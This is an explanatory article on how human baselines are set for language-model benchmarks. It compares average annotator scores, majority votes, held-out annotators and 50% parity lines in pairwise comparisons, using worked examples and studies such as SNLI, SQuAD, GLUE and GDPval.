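# Human baselines in language-model benchmarks: average annotator scores and the 50% line in pairwise comparisons

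## Two ways of scoring people on a language benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the responses. An item can be a question, a pair of sentences to compare or a request for a piece of writing. Developers run a model on the items and publish its total score, often next to a number for people. That second number is the *human baseline*, the score or line that readers take to represent human performance.

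A benchmark score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that scores 10% might be very weak, or it might be doing very well on an extremely hard test. *Best Practice* (2026) uses this example to explain why a human baseline helps. It is guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

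Researchers set the human baseline in two ways. When answers are right or wrong, they give the items to people and report their scores. When the task is to write something like a summary or a business plan, there is usually no answer key, so someone compares the model's work with a person's and picks the better one. The human baseline is then a 50% win rate for the model, and researchers don't score people to get it.

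### Marking people against an answer key

An *annotator* is a person who labels or answers the items of a dataset. Annotators often produce the answer key too. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset of sentence pairs built from photo captions. Annotators decide whether, given the first sentence, the second is definitely true, might be true, or is definitely false. One item pairs "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" with "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three of five annotators chose "might be true", one chose "definitely true" and one chose "definitely false". Three votes were enough to make "might be true" the *gold label*, the answer the benchmark counts as correct.

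Gold labels are often majority votes like this one, and some of the votes are close. All five annotators agreed on 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues put to a vote. About 2% of the pairs have no gold label because no answer got three votes. An individual's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, so the annotators who made the key would have got about one item in nine wrong when scored against it.

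*Accuracy* is the share of items that a person or a model gets right. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that evaluators use accuracy to measure both how well a model does on exactly these items and how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. The same ambiguity affects human scores, especially when people answer only a small sample of the test.

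An invented benchmark has ten sentences from film reviews, and the task is to say whether the reviewer liked the film. Three people, Ana, Bill and Cem, answer without seeing the gold labels.

| Sentence | Gold label | Ana | Bill | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I laughed from start to finish. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| You will want those two hours back. | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| The best thing she has done in years. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
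| Not the disaster everyone predicted. | yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes |
| The plot makes no sense at all. | no | no | no | no |
| Perfect for a long flight, if you need to sleep. | no | no | yes (wrong) | no |
| My kids asked to see it again. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Great trailer. | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| Three hours, and it felt like one. | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes |
| He has been worse, but only once. | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
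| **Accuracy** | | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The *average annotator score* is the mean of the annotators' individual scores, which here is (90 + 80 + 70) / 3 = 80%. The *majority-vote score* is the score from taking the answer most annotators chose for each question. No two of these people got the same sentence wrong, so at least two were right on every sentence and the majority-vote score is 100%.

A model that gets nine of the ten right is ten points above or ten points below the human baseline, depending on which of the two human scores the benchmark's creators reported.

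When there is no separate answer key, researchers can score a *held-out annotator* against the remaining annotators. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, describe this procedure for SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and think it probably underestimates human performance.

### Comparing work that has no key

A *generation task* has no single correct answer, and people or models respond to it with free text or another work product. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same boundary in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* They include open-ended writing, which evaluators assess for qualities such as fluency and coherence. They exclude classification and any output that a program can check by running it or by looking for an exact match.

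Two good summaries of the same article may hardly share a sentence, so an answer key doesn't work for scoring them. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) notes more generally that a few reference answers cannot cover the range of possible outputs.

One way around this is to use a *judge*, the person or model that says which of two responses is better. Of the text-generation papers from 2025 that Yang and colleagues examined, 46% used a language model to assess outputs in some way and 43% used people. Before 2023, less than 1% used a language model for this.

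In a second invented benchmark, a journalist and a model each summarise the same ten newspaper articles. For each article, a judge reads both summaries without knowing who wrote which. The journalist's summary is the *reference response*, the fixed response with which the judge compares each output. A reference response could also come from another model.

| Article | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
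|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better summary | model | human | tie | model | model | tie | human | tie | human | model |

The model has four wins, three ties and three losses. Its *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, counting each tie as half a win, which gives (4 + 1.5) / 10 = 55%. Its *wins-or-ties rate* is the share it wins or ties, which is (4 + 3) / 10 = 70%.

*Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026) gives formulas for three ways of scoring ties, including half credit. If ties earn nothing, the model above gets 4 / 10 = 40%. If the evaluator excludes ties, the model gets 4 / 7, or about 57%. The same ten verdicts can therefore put the model on either side of 50%, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which method produced it.

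A 50% win rate is the *parity line*, the rate to expect when the judge considers two sources of responses equally good. Every win for one side is a loss for the other, so equal sources should split the points evenly. The model's 55% is slightly above the line, but with ten articles the difference means almost nothing, since changing one win to a loss would lower the rate to 45%.

### What happens when the people change

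If Cem had been more careful and got all ten film reviews right, the average annotator score would have risen from 80% to 90%. The model would still have nine correct answers but would no longer be ahead of the human baseline.

If a careless journalist replaces the original one, the judge prefers the model's summary more often, and the model's win rate rises from 55% to, say, 80%. The parity line stays at 50% whatever the results, so the change of journalist shows up only in the model's score.

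Measured human scores differ from one study to the next. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers to set a human baseline for GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding tasks. On the task of judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the crowdworkers' majority vote scored 66.4 (a correlation with the gold labels, multiplied by 100). The majority vote in an earlier study scored 71.3, and Nangia and Bowman attributed the difference to that study's annotators, who were linguistics PhD students.

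People's scores on the same questions can differ widely depending on how they are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about pictures. The task isn't purely linguistic, but the experiment is unusually clean. Participants who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked got 81.0%. On one of the study's ten benchmarks, the gap was 24 points.

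Those differences affect whether a model outscores people. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues ran on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse of them and 6 beat the people who could take their time. They also reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of this type. In 52 there was no human baseline, and only one report gave a time limit for its annotators. Readers of the other reports with a baseline cannot tell which kind of human score is reported.

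GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, has a parity line. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare models' documents, spreadsheets and slide decks with a professional's version of the same job, without being told which was which. A later conference poster for *GDPval* reports several models above "the 50% parity line", with the best at roughly 74%. That figure is a wins-or-ties rate, which counts every tie in the model's favour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes GDPval results, shows the win rate by default and offers the wins-or-ties rate as an option.

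The professionals have no score of their own to list. If OpenAI had recruited weaker professionals, the models' percentages would presumably be higher, but the line would still be at 50%. The level of skill that the line represents therefore depends on who the people were, just as an average annotator score does, even though a fixed line looks more solid.

### The line belongs to the metric

Classification tasks commonly get a measured human score and generation tasks get a parity line, but this pairing isn't necessary. Judges can also rate a generated text without comparing it to another.

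*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes both kinds of judgment on answers to open-ended requests. For each of 50 requests, 25 annotators rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality, for a total of 18,750 ratings. The study also collected preferences between pairs of responses to the same request. The ratings have no 50% line, and the arithmetic doesn't determine what a typical human answer would score.

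The judge could also rate all twenty newspaper summaries from 1 to 5. If the journalist averages 3.8 and the model 4.0, the human baseline is 3.8. This baseline has to be measured, and it might have been 4.2 with another journalist.

Scoring in pairs can also give a parity line to a task that has an answer key. In the film-review example, we can compare the model with Cem sentence by sentence and give the win to whichever of them is right when the other is wrong. If the model's one mistake is on "The plot makes no sense at all", which Cem got right, the model wins three comparisons, loses one and ties six. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 60%.

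### Who the "average human" is

Reports of benchmark results often compare models with the "average human", a phrase that benchmark creators and researchers have used in at least four senses.

- It can be the mean of individual annotators. Declerck and colleagues describe a task called WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Four annotators' sets of answers scored between 79% and 82%, and the published human baseline is their average, 80%.
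- It can be a majority vote. Nangia and Bowman's overall figure for GLUE, 87.1, comes from the combined answers of five crowdworkers per item, so it need not match the score of any person who took the test.
- It can be a typical member of the public. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and compare a system with the median of that sample.
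- It can be a typical professional. The experts behind GDPval had 14 years of experience on average and at least four. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, also used specialists: their annotators were experienced practitioners of language technology, who averaged 77.6% on a set of text-comparison and sorting tasks where the best model got 80.1%.

These meanings of "human baseline" overlap, because a mean and a majority vote are ways of combining answers, while "the public" and "professionals" describe who gave them. Every measured baseline involves choosing both who answers and how to combine their answers. GLUE's baseline is a majority vote of crowdworkers. The mean score of linguistics PhD students would be a different number, but it could equally be called a human baseline.

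How researchers combine individual results can change the human score a great deal. *H-ARC* (2024) reports human results on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. With three attempts per puzzle, people solved 76.2% of the training puzzles on average, but 98.8% of those puzzles were solved by at least one participant. Both figures fairly describe human performance, so some researchers publish more than one level. *AGIEval* (2023), a benchmark that draws on school-leaving and admissions exams, gives one score for average test-takers and another for top ones, which for several of the exams means the top 1%.

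The term "human baseline" is even looser when it refers to the 50% line in pairwise comparisons. Each GDPval task comes with one professional's deliverable, so a model with a 50% win rate is on par with those particular deliverables. Whether they are typical of the occupation depends on whom OpenAI recruited.

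## Human scores computed from the dataset's own annotations

The cheapest way to get a human score is to reuse answers that a benchmark's creators have already paid for. Many datasets hold several people's answers to each test item because the creators wanted a reliable answer key. The creators can set aside one person's answers and mark them against the rest, without recruiting anyone to take the finished test. But the same people then both take the test and write the key, so the score depends heavily on how the creators separate the two roles.

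### SQuAD: one worker, then a vote

SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, in which the reader answers each question by picking out a stretch of text from a paragraph. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, which has more than 100,000 questions. A crowdworker wrote each question and marked the answer. For each question in the development set (used while building systems) and the test set, at least two more workers then marked their own answers, at a recommended speed of five questions in two minutes.

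Each of those questions therefore has at least three human answers. To get a human score, the researchers scored the second answer as if a system had produced it, using the others as the key. *Exact match* is the share of questions where the answer is identical to one in the key, ignoring punctuation and articles. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If one worker picks "monsoon trough" and the key has "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. Both of the worker's words are in the key, so precision is 2/2. They cover two of the key's four words, leaving out "the", so recall is 2/4. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.67.

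People got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most of the mismatches were over where the answer phrase begins and ends, not over the answer itself, so the 77% largely measures how consistently people choose those boundaries. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can presumably learn the workers' habits, but the workers themselves had no such practice.

*NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, using a different method, alongside the 90.5% that SQuAD's creators had measured on the development set. The best published system at the time scored 77.8%, about 3 points below the first figure and 13 below the second.

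Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, changed the method for SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer and that the reader has to recognize and leave unanswered. They hired additional crowdworkers to answer every development and test question, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question, and took the majority answer as the human prediction. They broke ties by choosing an answer over an abstention and a shorter answer over a longer one. Human performance on the test set was 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1. For SQuAD 1.1, a revised release of the first version, they list 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1, but say these figures probably underestimate human performance because they come from a single human's answers.

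Tedeschi and colleagues report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the best systems later beat the human exact-match score by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0. The margin may be smaller on SQuAD 2.0 partly because its human score comes from a vote among workers instead of one worker's answers. But the questions also changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much the vote contributed.

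The answer key also contains mistakes. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. About half of all the questions have this label, so if that rate holds throughout, a perfect reader would lose about 3.5 points.

People who quote these scores tend to leave out such details. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) states that systems passed the human F1 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018 and on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019. It describes the human benchmark as the score of a group of people answering multiple-choice questions, but neither version has multiple-choice questions, and the human score for 1.1 comes from one answer per question.

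### SNLI and MultiNLI: voters marked against their own vote

Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes SNLI's successor, MultiNLI, which takes its sentences from ten genres, including telephone calls, fiction and travel guides. In both datasets, one of the five votes on a pair's label comes from the person who wrote the second sentence.

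| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five votes agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| An individual's label matches the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| An individual's label matches the writer's label | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| The writer's label matches the gold label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

MultiNLI's 88.7% hides small differences between genres, from 87.1% for articles in the magazine *Slate* to 90.1% for letters.

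These scores were computed from existing annotations, without giving people a separate test. Bowman and colleagues reported the 89.0% as evidence that their labels were good. Two years later, Williams and colleagues apparently used the same figure as a human baseline when they wrote that the best SNLI model was within a few points of "human accuracy". A model close to the best at the time scored 86.7%.

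This baseline is obviously flawed because each annotator helped choose the gold label. In the SNLI pair about the woman in the fairy costume, "might be true" won with three of the five votes. Those three annotators count as correct, but if any one of them had voted differently, the label would have had only two votes, too few to become the gold label.

### The held-out annotator

The way to avoid this is to take the annotator's vote out of the key before marking. With *m* annotators, the score of annotator *j* is

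sⱼ = (items where *j* gives the same answer as the majority of the others) / (items that *j* labelled)

and the held-out annotator average is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m.

In the earlier film-review example, Ana and Bill gave the same answer on 70% of the sentences, Ana and Cem on 60%, and Bill and Cem on 50%. Holding out one person leaves two who often disagree, so the simplest method is to score that person against each of the other two and average the results. Ana then scores 65%, Bill 60% and Cem 55%. Their average is 60%, compared with 80% against the real key.

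The annotators lost 20 points because the answer key now includes other annotators' mistakes. For example, Ana loses a point when she answers correctly but the key contains Cem's wrong answer.

### How the estimator changes the score

A slightly more general case shows how much the choice of answer key can change a human score. Suppose the labels are yes or no, each annotator is right 85% of the time, and errors are independent, so one person's mistake on an item doesn't make the next person more likely to get it wrong.

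Suppose two annotators are each right 85% of the time, and one is scored against the other. They agree if both are right (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225) or both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225), so the score is 74.5%.

If the key is instead the majority vote of three other annotators, it is right when all three are right (0.85³ = 0.614) or exactly two are (3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.325), which is 93.9% of the time. The annotator being scored matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so the score is 0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 80.7%.

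An annotator who is one of the three voters differs from the majority label only when both other voters disagree with them. This happens when the annotator is right and both others are wrong (0.85 × 0.15² = 0.019), or when the annotator is wrong and both others are right (0.15 × 0.85² = 0.108). The combined probability is about 12.75%, so the annotator's score is 87.25%.

Finally, suppose five annotators vote on each answer, and their votes are checked against a perfect answer key from another source. At least three of the five are right 97.3% of the time.

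| Who is answering | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | the truth | 85% |
| One annotator | one other annotator | 74.5% |
| One annotator | majority of three others | 80.7% |
| One annotator | majority of three, including this annotator | 87.25% |
| Majority of five annotators | the truth | 97.3% |
| A system that is right 90% of the time | majority of three annotators | 85.1% |

The people are equally accurate in every row, and the system is more accurate than any one of them. It scores higher than the human baseline, as it should, if that baseline is the held-out score of 80.7%, but lower if the baseline is the 87.25% that people get when their own vote is included in the key. To match that higher baseline, the system would have to be right about 92.4% of the time, even though the people are right only 85% of the time.

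Each vote matters less when there are more voters. With five voters, as in SNLI, an annotator in this example would score 85.6% against the majority that includes them. That is close to the true 85% because the gain from having their own vote counted in the key roughly cancels the loss from the key's errors. This doesn't show that SNLI's 89.0% is accurate, since SNLI has three labels and its annotators' errors are surely not independent. But including the annotator's own vote is probably a smaller problem there than it would be with three voters.

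### Agreement as a supposed ceiling

Researchers often treated agreement between annotators as the highest score that a machine could reach. They reasoned that if two people agree on only 75% of the items, a machine can't be expected to do better. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that assert some version of this. They and a professional literature search service looked for the origin of the idea but found no source that establishes it, and none of the papers that asserted it cited one.

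The example above contradicts this. The annotators agree with each other 74.5% of the time, but a system that is right 90% of the time agrees with any one of them 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the time, and a perfect system does so 85% of the time. Mistakes by either annotator can make two annotators disagree, while a perfect system disagrees with an annotator only when that annotator is wrong.

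Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems, across six papers, that scored above the agreement between annotators. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Some of these comparisons are questionable because they use F1 for the system and *kappa* for the annotators. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two measures are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark names in a long text, but not for a yes/no task such as detecting lies in court testimony, the subject of one of the six papers. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) provides a clearer case. Its annotators labelled the grammar of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and programs that assign parts of speech had already reached accuracies above the agreement between these annotators.

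Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test the belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Each item is a number, and annotators are more likely to label higher numbers "yes" (the chance is 50% at 0 and 73% at 1). Two annotators each label half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learns from their labels. Both annotators and the model then label the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

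The model scores higher because it always gives the more likely label, while an annotator who sees an item at 1 still says "no" 27% of the time.

This first set-up strongly favours the model, since the annotators are noisy and the model has exactly the right form. Richie and colleagues therefore varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their standards differed, whether the model had all the information the annotators used, and whether its answers were random. The model beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked information the annotators had, and in seven of them its answers were also random. Differences between the annotators' standards helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

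Treating human agreement as a ceiling on system performance can lead researchers to pay for new annotations they may not need. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a dataset of human judgments of word similarity. Its creators collected new annotations partly because systems had reached the level of human agreement on older datasets, which they took to mean that those datasets were no longer useful.

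### When annotators make the same mistakes

The 85% example assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. Some items are harder than others, and some have a tempting wrong answer, which a majority vote can't correct if most annotators choose it. In SQuAD 2.0, the paragraph for each unanswerable question had to contain something that looked like an answer. When people wrongly answered one of these questions, they gave exactly that answer about half the time.

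Two extreme cases, in which each annotator is still right 85% of the time, illustrate the arithmetic. In the first, annotators are always right on 70% of the items and guess on the other 30%. In the second, they are always right on 85% of the items and all make the same mistake on the other 15%.

| | Independent errors | Guessing on 30% of items | Same mistake on 15% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator against the truth | 85% | 85% | 85% |
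| One annotator against another | 74.5% | 85% | 100% |
| Majority of five against the truth | 97.3% | 85% | 85% |
| A perfect system against one annotator | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If annotators guess on the hard items, the ceiling is real, because random guesses can't be predicted and no system can be expected to agree with an annotator more often than another annotator does. If annotators share their mistakes, a perfect system will score 15 points below them and could match them only by copying those mistakes. Majority voting, which raised accuracy from 85% to 97.3% when errors were independent, doesn't improve accuracy in either case.

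Real datasets are presumably a mixture. To see where disagreements fall, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three PhD students, 13 language models and a pool of 165 crowdworkers classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the crowdworkers agreed with them much less. When the students were divided about a text, the models and the crowdworkers were more divided too.

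The design has some weaknesses, since the three students were the paper's authors and drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models. They did repeat the analysis on three studies with their original, more detailed instructions, and the main findings held.

### When there is no right answer

Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but not if they could be about different boats. Careful readers can choose either interpretation unless the instructions specify one. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement increased both among people and between people and models.

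Better instructions don't always make annotators agree, because people have different views on some questions. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticises dataset creators for usually treating this variation as noise to minimise, which assumes that every item has one true label. The variation is easier to see with more annotators. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) compares SNLI's gold labels with the answers of a larger group and reports that, for a high percentage of the items, fewer than 80% of those answers matched the gold label.

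On items where people's opinions differ, a human score measures how often people agree with each other. Suppose 60% of people find each joke in a dataset offensive and the other 40% don't. Two random people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a system that always says "offensive" agrees with a random person 60% of the time. The system beats the human baseline by eight points only because it always gives the majority's opinion.

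### The alternative annotator test

Language models now do a lot of the labelling that people used to do, so researchers need to know when a model is an acceptable substitute. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out annotator into a statistical test for this. The alt-test, as they call it, needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and it doesn't need a separate answer key. It works like this:

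1. Hold out one annotator. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the held-out annotator, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the annotator's, and give the annotator a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. A draw gives both a point.
3. Divide each side's points by the number of items. The model's result is its estimated probability of doing as well as this annotator or better.
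4. Test whether the model's result is significantly higher than the annotator's result minus a cost parameter, ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

If the labels are numbers or free text, a measure of distance or similarity replaces the share of matching labels.

Calderon and colleagues define a model's "winning rate" as the proportion of annotators it beats, which is unrelated to the win rate in pairwise comparisons of outputs. To compare models, they prefer the *average advantage probability*, the mean of a model's results from step 3.

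The average advantage probability is easy to misread because draws count in the model's favour. Suppose one of the annotators who are right 85% of the time is held out, three others form the key, and another equally accurate person takes the model's place. That person would have an average advantage probability of 87.25%, since they do worse than the held-out annotator on only 12.75% of the items. A model with 87% may therefore be no better than an average annotator. The system that is right 90% of the time would have about 91%.

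The cost parameter ε reflects that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. With ε at 0.2, if a held-out expert scores 0.87, the model has to score significantly above 0.67. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. This may be a sensible tradeoff, but it isn't evidence that the model outperforms them. To test that claim, Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero.

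They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. For each dataset, the table shows the model with the highest average advantage probability when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | ε | Best model | Average advantage probability | Annotators beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | Gemini-Pro | 0.74 | 50% |
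| LGBTeen: emotional support in chatbot replies | 4 experts | 0.2 | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 75% |
| MT-Bench: which of two conversations is better | 3 experts | 0.2 | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0% |
| Framing: questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | GPT-4o | 0.92 | 100% |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | Gemini-Pro | 0.94 | 90% |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of the reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | GPT-4o | 0.90 | 90% |
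| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | Mistral-v3 | 0.62 | 0% |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 92% |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in photos | 6 skilled | 0.15 | Gemini-Pro | 0.81 | 100% |
| KiloGram: descriptions of tangram pictures | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | Gemini-Flash | 0.61 | 66% |

At least one model passes on eight of the ten datasets, and some models pass on a ninth, SummEval, when the prompt includes four worked examples. These results depend heavily on the choice of ε. The four models that Calderon and colleagues checked failed on every dataset but one with ε below 0.05, and passed almost everywhere with ε above 0.3. The results therefore support using these models as cheap substitutes on many tasks, but provide very little evidence that they were better than the annotators.

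The average advantage probability isn't comparable between datasets. Gemini-Flash passes on KiloGram with 0.61, while GPT-4o fails on MT-Bench with 0.77. Similarity scores for free text almost never tie, so 0.61 on KiloGram means the model was closer to the other annotators than the annotator it was compared with on 61% of the items, and further away on 39%. MT-Bench has many ties, which raise both the model's and the annotators' probabilities.

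On SummEval, Mistral-v3 comes first even though its ratings have a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings. Annotators gave summaries the top mark for consistency with the source 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top marks, while the other models did so only about 30% of the time. It passed the test on consistency by being as generous as the annotators, whether or not it could spot a bad summary. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

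They also prove that when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score, an average advantage probability of 1. That is reasonable if the majority is usually right. On the joke dataset, it would again reward a system for sharing the majority's opinion.

### Tests for annotators who don't overlap

The alt-test requires labels from the same few annotators across the dataset. But in many crowdsourced datasets, each person labels only a few items, or the creators never published who labelled what. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of the alt-test or a similar procedure, the Statistical Turing Test.

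For each item, their replacement draws a panel of, say, three human labels at random, then swaps one of them for the model's label. It computes the agreement within the all-human panels and within the mixed panels using *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It repeats this many times with resampled items. A model passes only if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the swap lowers alpha by less than the permitted loss, which is by default a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the permitted loss is 0.04, so the test has to show that the mixed panels' alpha is above 0.56. The Statistical Turing Test instead checks whether the two kinds of panel are equivalent, so it rejects a model that raises agreement.

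Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on the 20 datasets and got 201 usable pairs of model and dataset. The models passed in 71 pairs (35%). When each model used whichever of five prompting methods worked best for it, they passed in 95 (47%). Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset.

All of these tests are unreliable when annotators barely agree with each other. Suppose annotators label a yes/no dataset by flipping coins. A model that also flips a coin will match the remaining annotators as often as the held-out annotator does. Because the alt-test gives the model an allowance of ε, the model will pass once there are enough items. The panel test has the same weakness, since replacing an annotator with the model leaves alpha at about zero. This is why Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

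Professional work can come close to this. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) studied how people and models mark errors in translations, and warned that low human agreement makes the alt-test unreliable. On one standard test set, human agreement on the quality scores was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. The four models they tested, none among the strongest of 2026, usually agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

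Passages without any errors were an exception. When one annotator's list of error-free passages was scored against another's, the F1 was 0.10. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.15 against the human annotators, a statistically significant difference. The model beat the human baseline, but with scores this low, neither it nor the annotators would be of much use for finding error-free translations.

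## Human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

The human scores for SNLI and the first version of SQuAD came from answers that the datasets' creators already had. For GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, researchers mostly hired new people to take the tests. Both benchmarks are suites of English-language tasks, and the overall score, for humans as for models, is the average across tasks.

### GLUE: 20 practice items and a vote of five

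GLUE came out in April 2018 without an overall human score. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, GLUE's creators added one in February 2019, after Google's BERT model had raised the best score to 80.5.

To estimate the human score on GLUE, Nangia and Bowman recruited crowdworkers and gave them short instructions and 20 practice items for each task, with a button that revealed the answers. Workers who got less than 65% of the practice items right couldn't go on to the test. This was a weak filter, since they could look at the answers and then change their own, and Nangia and Bowman meant it only to encourage a reasonable effort. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for practice and $17 for the test.

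Workers then answered 500 randomly chosen test items per task, except on WNLI, a small task about what pronouns refer to, where they answered 145. Five workers answered each item, and their majority vote became the human answer. Two labels tied on about 2% of the MultiNLI items, and Nangia and Bowman chose the one that was more common in the development set.

Nangia and Bowman call their average human score of 87.1 on GLUE a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had little training. This disadvantage is clearest on a task that asks whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. People got an F1 of 59.5, while BERT, trained on 364,000 examples, got 72.1. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the dataset's labels. When they trained BERT on only 500 examples, its F1 fell to 51.2. Much of BERT's lead therefore came from having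 far more training than the workers.

Nangia and Bowman also looked at the items on which all five workers agreed. People averaged 93.7 on these and BERT 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. They take the large gains on some tasks as a sign that imprecise guidelines had lowered people's scores. That is plausible, but choosing items by human agreement also favours people, since a unanimous answer is more likely to be right than a 3–2 vote.

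### SuperGLUE: a different procedure for almost every source

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) chose the eight tasks in *SuperGLUE* from about 30 proposals, after testing people and BERT on many of them. They dropped a paraphrase task because BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%, and dropped others because people's lead over BERT was too small. People were therefore bound to start well ahead, and their average score was 89.8, against 71.5 for the best BERT-based system.

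Wang and colleagues ran their own human tests on four of the eight tasks. Crowdworkers first practised on up to 30 items and checked their answers against the correct ones. Those who did at least five items and scored at or above the median could take the test, which had 100 random items per task, or all 146 for WSC, another pronoun task. The human answer was again the majority answer of five workers, but this time all five came from the better-scoring half. Wang and colleagues used the same method for two diagnostic sets, AX-b and AX-g, which don't count towards the overall score.

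*SuperGLUE* used published human scores for the other four tasks. The score for RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, comes from GLUE. For WiC, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) gave four annotators 100 items each, and two of them had 50 items in common. The annotators didn't see the dictionary senses behind the gold labels. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took the average score of 80% as an estimate of the upper limit of human performance, but wrote that access to the definitions would have raised it substantially.

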